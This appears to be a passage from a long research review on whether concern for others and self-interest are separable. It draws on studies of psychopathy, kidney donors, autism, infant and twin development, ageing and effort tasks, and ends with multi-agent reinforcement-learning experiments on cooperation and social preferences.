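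In *An fMRI study of affective perspective taking in individuals with psychopathy* (Decety, Chen and colleagues, 2013), 121 male prisoners viewed painful situations and imagined that either they or somebody else was in pain. According to *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits*, regions involved in empathy became active in the highly psychopathic prisoners when they imagined their own pain but not when they imagined someone else's. Activity in their ventral striatum, a region that responds to reward, increased when they imagined another person in pain. This region responds to many things besides pleasure, so the increase doesn't necessarily mean that they enjoyed it.

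The two experiments may not conflict. Someone who is told to empathise with a person whose hand is being hurt can imagine that the hand is their own, and Decety's prisoners could do that. If Meffert's offenders did the same, their brain responses would look normal even if they were no more concerned about the person in the film. Decety and colleagues had the advantage of comparing prisoners with other prisoners, so imprisonment itself can't explain their result.

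It is also uncertain how closely any of this relates to helping. Keysers and Gazzola suspect that people's tendency to empathise is a better predictor than their ability to empathise of whether they will make sacrifices to help others. This is plausible, but the brain injury studies by Scheffer and Lockwood suggest that people who are more willing to empathise may not be more willing to help.

If the ability is preserved, low concern in psychopathy is more like a low weight than a missing part. Burghart and Mier discuss a possible mechanism, an "attentional bottleneck", in which people with psychopathy concentrate on whatever serves their current goal and fail to process the rest. They would then process a victim's distress only if it mattered to the goal.

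### Is self-interest intact?

Psychopathy is a clean case of separability only if people with little concern for others still want things for themselves about as much as anyone does. In 2010, Joshua Buckholtz and colleagues found signs that some of these people may want rewards more. They gave volunteers amphetamine and measured the release of dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in reward, in a brain region called the nucleus accumbens. In a separate scan, they measured activity in the same region while the volunteers waited for a chance to win money. Volunteers with more impulsive and antisocial traits released more dopamine and showed more activity while they waited.

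This fits someone with a high w_self and a low w_other, but the result was specific to the impulsive and antisocial traits. It does not show that callous people are especially keen on rewards, and some evidence suggests they are less keen. *A neurocognitive model of early onset persistent and desistant antisocial behavior* (van de Groep, Bos and colleagues, 2023) reviews a study of 17-year-olds whom police had first arrested as children. Those who were still antisocial had weaker responses to reward in the ventral striatum, which contains the nucleus accumbens, and stronger responses to loss in the amygdala, a region involved in fear. Callous traits were also associated with weaker responses to reward.

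If that pattern held generally, callous people would respond less both to their own gains and to other people's suffering, which would look more like bundling. But the studies differ in their tasks and in their participants' ages and criminal histories, and a brain response to money is at best an indirect measure of how much someone values it.

Psychopathy also affects learning from punishment. In a 1986 experiment by Joseph Newman and David Kosson, prisoners had to learn by trial and error when to respond and when to hold back. Psychopathic prisoners made more responses that lost them money than other prisoners did. But when the task involved only losses, they did as well as the others. They could evidently learn from punishment, but often failed to while they were pursuing a reward.

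The attentional bottleneck could explain this result too, since a person absorbed in winning would overlook the penalty. This complicates the evidence from psychopathy, because one problem might cause people to neglect both a stranger's distress and their own future losses. Maguire, Warman and colleagues (2024), in *The relationship between psychopathy and autism*, similarly suggest that someone who feels little fear may ignore bad consequences for themselves as well as for others.

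Emotional shallowness extends beyond feelings about others. Burghart and Mier found a correlation of 0.21 between psychopathy and alexithymia, which is difficulty identifying and describing one's own emotions.

This evidence means that researchers can't infer a normal self-interested disposition from selfish behavior alone. It doesn't show that psychopathy reduces self-interest. A gambler who keeps losing may want money as much as one who wins, and under the definitions used here, bad planning counts as low competence, not as a low w_self.

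### Choices that affect other people

Social dilemmas seem like a more direct test, because players can gain at another person's expense. James Rilling and colleagues (2007) scanned 30 people while they played a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Those with higher psychopathy scores, particularly the men, defected more often and were less likely to keep cooperating once both players were cooperating.

It is unclear how well this served them. With the payoffs from the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma example and ten rounds left, a player who keeps cooperating with a willing partner earns 3 a round, for a total of 30. A player who defects, and whose partner then defects in every later round, earns 5 once and then 1 a round, for a total of 14. A patient player with no concern for their partner would keep cooperating until near the end, so defecting early suggests impatience or distrust as well as selfishness.

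In a Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting can earn a player more if the partner doesn't retaliate much. Andreas Mokros and colleagues (2008) compared psychopathic offenders with healthy people in this game and found that the offenders cooperated less and earned more. This is reasonable evidence that low concern for others and effective pursuit of one's own payoff can occur together. Like others of its kind, the game can't show whether the offenders had an unusually low w_other or an unusually high w_self.

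In *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment*, Lulla, Collins and colleagues (2026) tried to cover empathy, risk-taking and strategy in one study of 318 adults recruited online. Participants completed questionnaires on empathy and the Dark Triad (Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy). They also placed bets, judged moral dilemmas and inflated a virtual balloon that earned more with each pump but might burst. In a game called FlipIt, an attacker pays to take control of resources from a defender. Another task let participants lie to someone to earn more at that person's expense.

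Lulla and colleagues analyzed the 277 people with complete data using LASSO, a kind of regression that drops predictors that add little. It dropped risk-taking and performance in FlipIt, and kept four predictors of psychopathy: two measures of affective empathy, being male, and age. The strongest was affective dissonance, which means enjoying other people's pain or being annoyed by their happiness. Together, the four predictors accounted for about 54% of the variation in psychopathy scores.

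Psychopathy was linked to low concern and not to how people pursue their own ends, as separability predicts, but this pattern more likely reflects how the traits were measured. The lying task and the moral dilemmas also showed no link to psychopathy, so if the result showed that psychopathy is unrelated to self-interest, it would also show that psychopathy is unrelated to cheating people for money. Two questionnaires about callous feelings agree with each other much better than either agrees with a short task, and the lying task, for instance, had only three trials in which lying paid.

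The games were also poor measures of self-interest. Bursting a balloon through over-inflation shows a taste for risk or bad judgement, not how much someone values the money. FlipIt participants played against a computer, so they had nobody to be considerate towards. The study does support a link between psychopathy and affective empathy, at least as people describe themselves. (The second half, in which the researchers trained language models on Dark Triad questionnaires, belongs with the evidence on fine-tuning.)

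The grip task that Lockwood and colleagues used would be more informative here. If callous people squeezed the handle as hard as anyone to earn credits for themselves, but much less hard for a stranger, that would be good evidence that concern for others can be low while self-interest is intact. If they squeezed less hard for both, that would favour bundling.

### Prisoners and overlapping traits

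Prison samples make this evidence harder to interpret because many prisoners have histories of drug use, violence or poor schooling, any of which could affect empathy or responses to reward. Campos and colleagues found that antisocial groups had a larger deficit in cognitive empathy (0.43 standard deviations) than in affective empathy (0.11), the reverse of the pattern for psychopathy. A study that compares psychopathic prisoners with people who have never been in prison will therefore mix the two patterns.

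Prison studies also sample only people who were caught. Someone callous, patient and good at planning is more likely to be running a business, or at least to have avoided arrest. Such people are the best example of self-interest without concern for others, but they are also the people prison studies are most likely to miss.

Studies of the general population help with this but have a different difficulty, because antisocial traits tend to occur together. *Neural responses to others' pain vary with psychopathic traits* (Seara-Cardoso, Viding and colleagues, 2015) tested healthy men outside prison. Men with stronger interpersonal and affective traits had weaker responses to others' pain in several regions, including the anterior insula. *A Systematic Literature Review of Neuroimaging of Psychopathic Traits* reports the opposite relationship for antisocial lifestyle traits, so a single total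 score could hide both effects.

Lulla and colleagues describe the common core of the Dark Triad as a tendency to maximise one's own benefit while disregarding, accepting or provoking harm to others. This description combines self-interest with low concern for others, so a person could score highly by caring very little about others, by wanting a great deal for themselves, or both. Correlations among such traits can't show that low concern and strong self-interest are bundled in people, because the questionnaires already combine them.

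### Are kidney donors the opposite of psychopaths?

A few people give a kidney to a stranger, despite the surgery and some lasting risk. Abigail Marsh and colleagues (2014) compared 19 such donors with 20 other people. The donors had a larger right amygdala, which responded more strongly to frightened faces, and those with stronger responses were better at recognising fear. Some studies of psychopathy have found the reverse, so Marsh and colleagues proposed a continuum of caring, with extraordinary altruists at one end and psychopaths at the other.

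The amygdala evidence for this idea is weak at the psychopathic end. van de Groep and colleagues note that most studies of psychopathic traits and the amygdala have found no relationship between them. Hospitals also screen donors for physical and mental health, so donors differ from the average person in ways unrelated to altruism.

Later behavioural work from Marsh's group gives better support. People chose between keeping money and sharing it with recipients who ranged from their closest friend or relative to a near stranger. Most people's generosity falls steeply as the recipient becomes more distant, but donors' generosity fell less steeply. This suggests that donors give unusually high weight to strangers, because a lack of interest in money would make them more generous to everybody, including close friends.

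Donors and psychopaths might therefore be at opposite ends of a scale for w_other without being opposites in other respects. Psychopathy includes boldness and disinhibition, but there is no obvious reason for donors to be timid or exceptionally self-controlled, and volunteering for surgery probably takes some boldness. Giving away a kidney doesn't show a low w_self either, because someone can value their own health as much as most people do and still value a stranger's life enough to donate. If donors' w_self is typical, concern for others can vary a great deal in both directions while self-interest stays roughly normal, but showing this would require measuring donors' self-interest separately.

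### Autism as the converse case

Researchers often propose that autism and psychopathy form a double dissociation, in which cognitive empathy is weak and affective empathy intact in autism, with the reverse in psychopathy. Maguire and colleagues reviewed 36 studies of the two conditions and found this contrast among adults. They also cite evidence that autistic people are distressed when they believe they have hurt someone. People can apparently care about what someone feels without knowing what it is.

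In *Aberrant motor contagion of emotions in psychopathy and high-functioning autism*, researchers scanned the brains of 19 psychopathic offenders, 20 autistic men and 19 other men while they watched emotional faces or heard laughter and crying. Both the offenders and the autistic men showed weaker responses than the other men in regions involved in movement and bodily sensation. The autistic men's differences were smaller and limited to certain emotions, so the two groups differed partly in degree.

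Maguire and colleagues also found that autistic people scored higher on callous traits than the general population. Some of this may be a fault of the questionnaires, which can score people who don't show emotion as not having any. Scientific American's *Empathy as a choice part 2* points out that inability is hard to tell from low motivation in autism too. Someone who rarely works out what others are feeling may find it difficult, or may be thinking about other things.

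*Therapeutic modulation of empathy* (2026) reviews evidence that drugs and brain stimulation affect cognitive and affective empathy differently. Because this evidence doesn't depend on comparing diagnoses, it makes it more likely that the two kinds of empathy are separable even if the contrast between autism and psychopathy turns out to be exaggerated.

However, a double dissociation between two kinds of empathy does not establish one between concern and self-interest. That would also require the converse of psychopathy, an adult who cares about other people as much as ever but has almost stopped seeking anything for themselves. In the grip task, such a person would work to earn credits for the stranger but choose to rest when the credits were their own. Autistic people do not generally fit this description, and there is no evidence that kidney donors do.

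## Evidence from development, from infancy to old age

Studies of adults can't show whether concern for others and pursuit of one's own reward formed together, because both have already formed by adulthood. If the two were a single thing, they should appear at about the same age and have the same causes, and a child who lost one should lose the other. Studies of ageing may also supply a case that the clinical work lacks, the converse of psychopathy, in which pursuit of one's own reward weakens but concern for others remains.

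### Concern in the first year

Psychologists used to think that concern for others begins in the second year of life. Martin Hoffman, whose theory was the most influential, believed that young babies cry when another baby cries because they can't tell the other's distress from their own. On his view, they can feel concern for others only once they understand that other people are separate from them, a step that researchers usually date by when children recognise themselves in a mirror.

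Infants seem to have a rough sense of themselves as separate from others. *Prosocial and Aggressive Behavior* (2021) describes experiments in which infants could tell a recording of their own cry from another baby's. In *Concern for Others in the First Year of Life*, Davidov, Zahn-Waxler and colleagues argue that concern requires only a rough sense of this kind, and that passing the mirror test is too strict a requirement.

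In *Caring babies*, Davidov, Paz and colleagues (2020) followed 165 Israeli infants from 3 to 18 months of age. At each of four home visits, the mother pretended to hurt her finger, an experimenter pretended to hurt her knee, and the baby watched a video of another baby crying. Coders rated the baby's concern from 0 to 3, looking for a face that turned serious, a furrowed brow or a sympathetic sound while the baby attended to the victim. For comparison, the mother read aloud from a science textbook and the baby watched a video of another baby babbling.

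Three-month-olds averaged 0.64 during the distressing scenes and 0.25 during the neutral ones. At six months the averages were 1.02 and 0.27. The babies seldom became upset themselves, and no more often when someone was crying than when their mother was reading. The coders could hear the crying, which might have biased them, so another coder rated 120 clips of six-month-olds with the sound off and without knowing what each baby was watching. The difference between the distressing and neutral scenes remained.

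An average of 0.64 out of 3 means brief or weak concern, and a coder can only infer concern from a face. Most of the three-month-olds smiled at some point during the distressing scenes, though the babies who smiled showed no less concern than the others. The ratings are more believable because babies who showed more concern at 6 months had higher odds of trying to help or comfort someone at 18 months (an odds ratio of 2.9). However, the combined empathy scores at 12 months did not clearly predict helping.

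The babies apparently cared, at least a little, well before they could help. None tried to help at 3 or 6 months, but 14% did at 12 months and 41% at 18 months. Concern only doubled over the whole period.

Babies also pursue their own rewards at about this age. In experiments that began in the 1960s, the psychologist Carolyn Rovee-Collier tied a ribbon from a baby's ankle to a mobile above the crib, so that kicking made the mobile move. Babies of two to three months soon learned to kick more. The two dispositions seem to appear at roughly the same time, but this is weak evidence that they are bundled, because traits can appear within a few months of each other without one causing the other, as first teeth and crawling do.

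A stronger test would measure how hard each baby works for its own reward and compare that with its concern. Davidov and colleagues compared concern with self-distress, in which someone else's crying overwhelms the baby. They found that the two were unrelated or that babies with more of one had less of the other, and they take this as a sign of two separate systems. But self-distress is different from wanting things for oneself.

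The early age fits Byrnes's view that kindness comes from innate rewards but doesn't prove it, because a three-month-old has already spent three months with people who feed and comfort it.

### Indifference and hostility in toddlers

A toddler who shows no concern for someone in pain may be uninterested, or may laugh or lash out. In *Early concern and disregard for others as predictors of antisocial behavior*, Rhee, Friedman and colleagues (2013) scored these reactions separately in 956 twins in Colorado, observed between the ages of 14 and 36 months. They defined "disregard" as anger, hostility, aggression or amusement at the victim's distress. Parents, teachers and eventually the twins themselves reported on the twins' antisocial behaviour up to age 17.

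Disregard predicted antisocial behaviour well. After adjusting for concern, toddlers who scored one standard deviation higher on disregard later scored 0.58 standard deviations higher on a measure of antisocial behaviour that combined all the reports. To the researchers' surprise, low concern did not predict antisocial behaviour. In *The association between toddlerhood empathy deficits and antisocial personality disorder symptoms*, Rhee, Woodward and colleagues (2020) followed the same twins to age 23 and found the same pattern. Early disregard also predicted the interpersonal and emotional side of psychopathy in adulthood, but not the impulsive side.

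The two-weight formula suggests why indifference and hostility might have such different consequences. Indifferent children have a w_other near zero, so they have no reason to help anyone, but also no reason to hurt anyone unless they gain from it. Children who enjoy another's pain have a w_other below zero and will sometimes hurt people even when it leaves them worse off. Psychiatric News' *Early Disregard for Others' Pain May Foretell Antisocial Behavior* describes another explanation from Rhee's team, that some of the toddlers who showed little concern may have been on the autism spectrum.

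Antisocial behaviour is a poor measure of whether someone lacks concern, so studies of delinquents and prisoners may miss many people who care little about others.

### What twin studies can show

Twin studies compare identical twins, who share all their genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. The simplest estimate of heritability, the share of the differences between people that comes from genetic differences, is

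heritability = 2 × (correlation between identical twins − correlation between fraternal twins).

If identical twins correlate at 0.70 on some trait and fraternal twins at 0.40, the heritability is twice the difference between these correlations, or 60%. Genes explain 0.60 of the 0.70 correlation between identical twins, and the environment they share, such as their home, explains the remaining 0.10. The other 30% of the differences in the trait comes from experiences that only one twin has and from measurement error. The method assumes that parents don't treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait.

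Much of this research concerns callous-unemotional traits, the childhood counterpart of the emotional side of psychopathy. Children with these traits show little guilt or empathy and have shallow emotions. *Psychopathic personality traits in 5 year old twins* summarizes a well-known study in which Essi Viding and colleagues used teachers' ratings of seven-year-old twins and found that high callous-unemotional traits were 67% heritable. Antisocial behaviour was 81% heritable in children who had these traits and 30% in children who didn't.

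Those last two figures suggest that there are two kinds of antisocial child, and that genes matter much more for the callous kind. The study alone can't establish this, because its margins of error were so wide that the first figure could have been as low as 50% and the second as high as 70%. A recent survey of research on conduct problems, *Annual Research Review* (2025), also reports this difference, so the difference is probably real, though its size is uncertain.

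Larger samples also give high heritability estimates for callousness itself. *Genetic and environmental influences on the developmental trajectory of callous‐unemotional traits* (Takahashi, Pease and colleagues, 2020) used mothers' ratings of 8,958 pairs of twins at four ages between 7 and 16. Genes explained 76.5% of the differences in where children started but only 43.6% of the differences in how they changed afterwards. Estimates also depend on who does the rating. In *Using twin-pairs to assess potential bias in polygenic prediction of externalising behaviours* (2025), the shared environment explained between 7% and 37% of the differences in parents' ratings of callous-unemotional traits, whereas Viding's team had found almost no such effect in teachers' ratings.

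Rhee and colleagues found that the link between a toddler's disregard for others and later antisocial behaviour came from the environment that twins share, which could include harsh parenting or a rough neighbourhood. This doesn't contradict the findings on callousness, because a trait can be highly heritable while its connection to some later behaviour depends on the shared environment.

None of these figures shows whether concern and self-interest share causes. Two traits could each be 70% heritable and have no genes in common. To find shared causes, researchers have to compare one twin's score on the first trait with the other twin's score on the second. If a girl's concern predicts her twin sister's self-interest better when the twins are identical than when they are fraternal, some of the same genes probably affect both traits.

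The twin study closest to this question, Krueger, Hicks and McGue's *Altruism and Antisocial Behavior* (2001), tested whether altruism and antisocial behaviour are opposite ends of one scale. It found no correlation between them. Altruism was linked mainly to the family environment, individual experiences and a tendency towards positive emotions. Antisocial behaviour was linked mainly to genes, individual experiences, negative emotions and a lack of restraint.

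Later evidence is less clear. *Longitudinal associations between youth prosocial behavior and dimensions of psychopathology* (2024) reports that young people with more conduct problems consistently described themselves as less prosocial (a coefficient of −0.35). The relationship is real but accounts for only 12% of the variation. Evidence for the contrast in causes is weaker still. *Genetic and environmental contributions to prosocial behaviour* (2007) reports that several studies have found that genes explain about half of the differences in adult altruism.

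A more basic problem is that antisocial behaviour is not the same as self-interest. Fighting, truancy and reckless driving often harm the person who does them, so a selfish person with good judgement would avoid them. The results make it unlikely that treating people well and treating them badly are opposite ends of a single trait, but they don't show whether people who help a great deal also want less for themselves.

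### Children who use both kindness and force

The developmental psychologist Patricia Hawley has studied children who deliberately combine prosocial and coercive tactics to get scarce things, such as toys, attention or a turn in a game. Prosocial tactics include offering help or promising a favour in return, and coercive ones include threats and tricks. In a 2003 survey of German schoolchildren, Hawley called those who scored in the top third for both "bistrategic controllers". These children were the most successful at getting what they wanted. Their classmates saw them as aggressive but still liked them better than the children who relied on coercion alone.

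Such a group would exist even if the two tactics were unrelated, since a third of a third of all children, or about 11%, would be in the top third for both. How well the combination worked matters more. It suggests that a child can be very helpful because helping is an effective way to get things, as cooperation is in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

Hawley's children may nevertheless care about others as much as anyone does. A child with a high w_self and a w_other of zero would help whenever it stood to gain, but a child with two high weights might behave almost identically in the playground. You could tell them apart by giving them a chance to help someone anonymously, with nothing to gain. Most questionnaires about children's prosocial behaviour essentially count helpful acts, which is not enough to distinguish the two.

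### Brain damage in infancy

In 1999, Steven Anderson and colleagues described two adults who had suffered damage to the prefrontal cortex, the front part of the brain, before they were 16 months old. The woman was run over by a vehicle at 15 months, and the man had a tumour removed at three months. Both grew up in stable homes with siblings who developed normally, and both scored normally on intelligence tests.

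Two people who had damage to the same part of the brain early in life grew up to lie and steal, and they showed little guilt about it. Each had a child and neglected it. When researchers gave them moral dilemmas, they reasoned much like young children, mostly about how to avoid punishment. People who injure this part of the brain as adults can usually still explain right and wrong, even when they behave badly, so the early damage may have prevented these two from learning it.

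They were also very bad at looking after themselves. They couldn't keep jobs or manage money, and they depended on other people for support. In a card game where some decks pay well at first but lose money in the long run, they never learned to avoid the bad decks. (Kwak and colleagues later adapted this game for their experiment with charity.)

These two stole things because they wanted them, so their desire for rewards seems to have survived, even though they appear to have lost self-interest along with concern for others. They lacked the ability to take account of later consequences, which is a matter of competence. That deficit could explain much of the harm they did to themselves, and perhaps some of the harm they did to others.

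The adult patients in Lockwood's grip experiment, who had damage low in the same part of the brain, became less willing to work for a stranger but not for themselves. The difference from Anderson's patients might be due to the timing of the injury, its exact location, or the fact that nobody gave Anderson's patients an effort task. An early injury can also do indirect damage over decades, because parents, teachers and other children respond to a difficult child. Anderson studied only two patients, so their histories show what can happen after such an injury but not what usually happens.

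### Learning what benefits someone else

Card games of this kind depend on learning, and psychologists can measure separately how fast a person learns what benefits themselves and how fast they learn what benefits someone else. The standard model assumes that a person keeps an estimate, Q, of how rewarding each option is and corrects it after every outcome:

Q ← Q + α(R − Q)

R is the reward, which is 1 if the person wins points and 0 if they don't. R − Q is the prediction error, or how much better the outcome was than the person expected. The learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, determines how much of that error goes into the new estimate. To model learning for others, researchers give each beneficiary a separate α.

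Suppose someone has a learning rate of 0.3 when playing for herself and 0.1 when playing for a stranger. In each case she starts with an estimate of zero for a new symbol, picks it twice, and wins only the first time.

| Trial | R | Q when playing for herself (α = 0.3) | Q when playing for the stranger (α = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 + 0.3 × (1 − 0) = 0.30 | 0 + 0.1 × (1 − 0) = 0.10 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 + 0.3 × (0 − 0.30) = 0.21 | 0.10 + 0.1 × (0 − 0.10) = 0.09 |

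She has seen exactly the same outcomes but thinks better of the symbol when she is playing for herself. A second equation turns these estimates into choices. If the only alternative is a symbol with an estimate of zero, the probability of choosing the first one is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−Q/β)),

where β measures how random the person's choices are. With a β of 0.1, she would choose the symbol again 89% of the time for herself and 71% of the time for the stranger.

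In *Ageing is associated with disrupted reinforcement learning*, Cutler, Wittmann and colleagues (2021) used this model to compare 75 people aged 18 to 36 with 77 people aged 60 to 80. On each trial, participants chose between two symbols, one that paid out 75% of the time and one that paid out 25% of the time. They played some blocks for themselves, some for a stranger and some for nobody, with 48 trials of each. Before starting, they waved to the stranger's gloved hand through a doorway. The stranger would never know who had earned the money. Earning it cost the participant nothing, unlike giving in the Dictator Game.

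The younger adults learned faster for themselves than for the stranger. The older adults learned more slowly than the younger ones for themselves, but about as fast for the stranger. A Bayesian test favoured no difference between the age groups in learning for the stranger by about four to one.

This looks like a mild form of the missing converse of psychopathy. Together with the result from Lockwood's patients, it resembles a double dissociation, but one experiment measured effort and the other learning. Old age is also not an intervention in the way an injury is. The younger and older groups were born about half a century apart, and the older people were probably richer, so a bonus of up to £5 may have meant less to them.

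There are further reasons for caution. The younger adults learned no faster for the stranger than for nobody, so they showed little specifically prosocial learning that could decline with age. The older adults did learn faster for the stranger than for nobody, which suggests that they cared more about the stranger than the younger adults did. But this difference between the age groups appeared only in the model's estimated learning rates. The older adults actually chose the better symbol less often than the younger adults (64% of the time, against 80%), and this gap did not depend reliably on who got the points.

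A learning rate also may not measure concern. Suppose someone values a stranger's reward half as much as her own. Her R for the stranger is then 0.5 instead of 1, which halves every estimate of Q. In the choice equation, halving Q has the same effect as doubling β, so a low w_other should make her choices for the stranger more random without slowing her learning. The best of the four models that Cutler and colleagues compared had three learning rates and a single β. None of the four had a single learning rate and separate values of β, which is the model the two-weight formula implies. A lower learning rate may instead mean that people pay less attention to the results when someone else gets the points. That could reflect a lack of concern, but it differs from giving those points less weight.

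Among the older adults, those with more callous traits, meaning less self-reported empathy and guilt, learned more slowly for the stranger (a correlation of −0.33) but not for themselves, as we would expect if concern for others and self-interest are separable. Among the younger adults, however, the correlation with learning for the stranger was +0.21, which is in the opposite direction and could easily be chance. If learning rates measured concern directly, the relationship should hold at any age.

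Kwak and colleagues' card game, whose players were all between 18 and 36, gave somewhat different results, because more altruistic people did learn better for the charity. Thirty-six players learned to choose well for both themselves and the charity, 12 only for themselves and 7 only for the charity. The last two groups show that people can learn to choose well for either party alone, although some of those players must have just missed the cut-off for the other skill. The large first group is weak evidence of bundling, because one of the four decks paid both parties, and a completely selfish player who settled on it would count as having learned for both.

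### Working for someone else

Effort experiments come closer to measuring how much people value their own rewards and those of others. When Lockwood's group gave the grip task to younger and older adults in 2021, the older adults were more willing than the younger ones to work for a stranger, and they squeezed just as hard for the stranger as for themselves. These results make it more likely that concern for strangers grows with age, and that the result from the learning task isn't only due to a decline in interest in one's own rewards.

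Most experiments have tested younger people, who reliably work less for others than for themselves. Zheng and Tang (2026), in *Effort produces after-effects costly for others but valued for self*, had 40 Chinese students press a button with the little finger of their weaker hand, at 10% to 90% of their maximum rate, to win small sums for themselves or a stranger. In a second task, the students chose between doing this work and taking a smaller sum without working. They were less willing to work for the stranger, and effort reduced the value of a reward about twice as steeply when the stranger received it. Lockwood's earlier grip experiment found almost the same ratio.

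In the newer part of the experiment, Zheng and Tang used scalp electrodes to record the students' electrical response to rewards after the work was done. This response is larger when people win. When the stakes were high, harder work led to a smaller response to the stranger's reward. The response to the students' own rewards tended to grow with effort, although this result was borderline on its own (p = 0.056). People often value things more when they have worked for them, but this may not extend to things they have earned for others.

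Effort changed the two responses in opposite directions, which suggests that the brain doesn't just give the stranger's reward a lower weight. A lower weight should have produced a smaller change for the stranger, but in the same direction. People may, for example, have resented working hard for someone else's gain. However, the sample was small, and Zheng and Tang had left out five people who never chose to work for at least one of the two beneficiaries. Some of these five may have been the least prosocial people in the group.

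A single w_other may be too simple. Earlier laboratory experiments had found that people give up more money to spare a stranger an electric shock than to spare themselves one. This would mean that they put more weight on a stranger's pain than on their own, even though they put less weight on a stranger's money than on their own. In *Prosocial Behavior Is Associated With Transdiagnostic Markers of Affective Sensitivity*, Contreras-Huerta, Lockwood and colleagues (2020) gave 325 Americans a hypothetical version of the shock task and a real task in which they ticked boxes to earn money. People who described themselves as more emotionally reactive were both less willing to profit from a stranger's pain and more willing to work for a stranger's benefit, so the two kinds of concern are related. But the shock task may partly measure guilt, because the participant would be causing the pain.

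Zheng and Tang also found that students who were more put off by effort when working for themselves were more put off by it when working for the stranger, but this correlation of 0.52 does not by itself show bundling. Each discount is the unpleasantness of the effort divided by a weight, so the discounts could correlate even if the weights were unrelated. Suppose everyone has a w_self of 1 and a w_other of 0.5, and people differ only in how unpleasant they find pressing a button. Someone with an unpleasantness of 0.05 has discounts of 0.05 for herself and 0.10 for the stranger, while someone with an unpleasantness of 0.10 has discounts of 0.10 and 0.20. The discounts would correlate perfectly although the weights never vary. To find out whether the weights rise and fall together, an experimenter would need to measure separately how much each person dislikes the effort.

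## Reinforcement learning agents trained without human data

Many reinforcement learning agents start with random behaviour and learn only by playing simple video games, so they have no human writing or kindness to copy. If competence alone produced concern for others, some agents rewarded only for their own score should start helping others even when this lowers that score.

### What self-interested agents learn

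In *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas* (2017), Leibo, Zambaldi and colleagues trained pairs of agents on two games. Each agent was a small neural network that learned from its own rewards and treated the other agent as part of the environment.

In Gathering, two players collect apples worth one point each, and every apple grows back after a delay. Players can also fire a beam, and a player hit twice is removed from the game for a while. Firing earns no points, but the remaining player can take all the apples while the other is gone, so frequent firing counts as defection. In Wolfpack, two wolves chase a prey. When either wolf touches it, every wolf within a certain distance gets a reward, which is larger if both are there. Hunting alone counts as defection.

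Scarcity made the agents in Gathering aggressive. After 40 million steps of training, they fired often if apples grew back slowly or if a hit removed the rival for a long time. They fired much less when apples were plentiful, because a player that can't pick all the apples gains nothing by removing its rival. In Wolfpack, which has no direct equivalent of scarcity, a bigger bonus for joint captures made the wolves hunt together more. Sometimes one wolf found the prey and waited for the other to arrive. The waiting wolf's reward function counted only its own share of the catch, even though its behavior looked considerate.

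Larger networks defected more in Gathering and less in Wolfpack. Leibo and colleagues explain that larger networks were better able to learn the harder behaviour in each game. In Gathering, the harder behaviour is defection, because hitting a moving rival takes skill, while picking apples hardly depends on the other player. In Wolfpack, it is cooperation, because hunting together takes coordination and hunting alone is easy.

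Greater capacity can therefore favour aggression in one game and cooperation in another without any change in the reward function, and so in w_self or w_other. That is decent evidence against a simple link between competence and concern. But even the larger networks were tiny by current standards, and there is no evidence that they represented the other player as having interests. We can't learn from this experiment what an agent would do if it understood that it was harming someone.

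Agents that gave more weight to future rewards defected more in both games, whereas in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma patient players have a reason to cooperate. In Gathering, firing takes time away from picking apples but leaves more of them for later, so it appeals more to agents that value future rewards.

### Writing concern into the reward function

*Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas* (Hughes, Leibo and colleagues, 2018) tested whether an extra term in the reward function would make agents cooperate in two five-player games. In Cleanup, apples grow only if somebody leaves the orchard to remove waste from the water supply. In Harvest, apples grow back faster when other apples are nearby, and never grow back in an area that players have stripped bare. In both games a player can fine another; the player who imposes the fine loses one point and the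 player who is fined loses 50. Agents that learned only from their own points did badly in both games.

The added term comes from an economic model of inequity aversion, a dislike of unequal outcomes. With two players, the formula is

U = own reward − α × max(other's reward − own reward, 0) − β × max(own reward − other's reward, 0).

The first penalty applies to a player who is behind and the second to a player who is ahead. Hughes and colleagues compare them to envy and guilt. In larger groups, each penalty is an average over the other players. Players in a video game earn points at different moments, so the agents compare running totals that give older rewards less weight.

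Rearranging the formula shows how it relates to the two weights:

- When ahead: U = (1 − β) × own reward + β × other's reward
- When behind: U = (1 + α) × own reward − α × other's reward

Suppose α is 0.5 and β is 0.25. A player with 10 points whose partner has 4 has a w_self of 0.75 and a w_other of 0.25, so U is 8.5. If the player has 4 points and the partner has 10, w_self is 1.5 and w_other is −0.5, so U is only 1. The formula bundles the two dispositions, because increasing β raises w_other and lowers w_self by the same amount. This bundling comes from the designer's choice of formula and is not evidence of what agents learn.

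Guilt worked well in Cleanup. In groups of five guilty agents, two regularly cleaned and everyone had apples to pick. Envy worked better in Harvest, where a single envious agent stopped the others from overharvesting by fining them when they got ahead. The fines wasted a great many points. A good outcome for the group is also poor evidence of concern, since here the agent responsible for it had a negative w_other whenever it was behind.

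When Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties, the benefits disappeared. Taking too many apples brings an immediate reward but does its damage much later, and these agents are bad at connecting the two. An immediate penalty warns them of the damage early. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from helping agents learn the long-term consequences of overharvesting, which would matter to a selfish agent as well.

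*Social diversity and social preferences in mixed-motive reinforcement learning*, by Kevin McKee and colleagues, uses social value orientation instead. Each agent has a target angle, and loses reward when the actual distribution of points differs from it:

U = own reward − w × |target angle − actual angle|

The actual angle is the arctangent of the others' average reward divided by the agent's own. It is 45° whether everyone gets 10 points or everyone gets 1, so the penalty is the same in both cases. In the two-weight formula, by contrast, another player's gain always increases the agent's reward if w_other is positive.

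McKee and colleagues trained populations of 30 agents, which played in groups of five. In some populations all agents had the same target, and in others the targets were spread around an average. The table shows total points and an equality score, which is 1 when all agents earn the same and 0 when one agent gets everything. The version of Harvest used here has separate patches of apples.

| Target angles in the population | Harvest: points | Harvest: equality | Cleanup: points | Cleanup: equality |
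|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 0° (selfish) | 588 | 0.90 | −10 | 0.16 |
| All 45° | 666 | 0.97 | 1 | 0.54 |
| All 90° (altruistic) | 1,553 | 0.29 | 564 | 0.41 |
| Mixed, average 75° | 1,168 | 0.76 | 1,939 | 0.87 |

The altruistic populations earned many points, but a few agents collected most of them. An agent with a target of 90° gets closest to that target when others earn points and it earns none. If every agent tries to give the points away, some agents still have to collect them, and a minority specialised in doing so.

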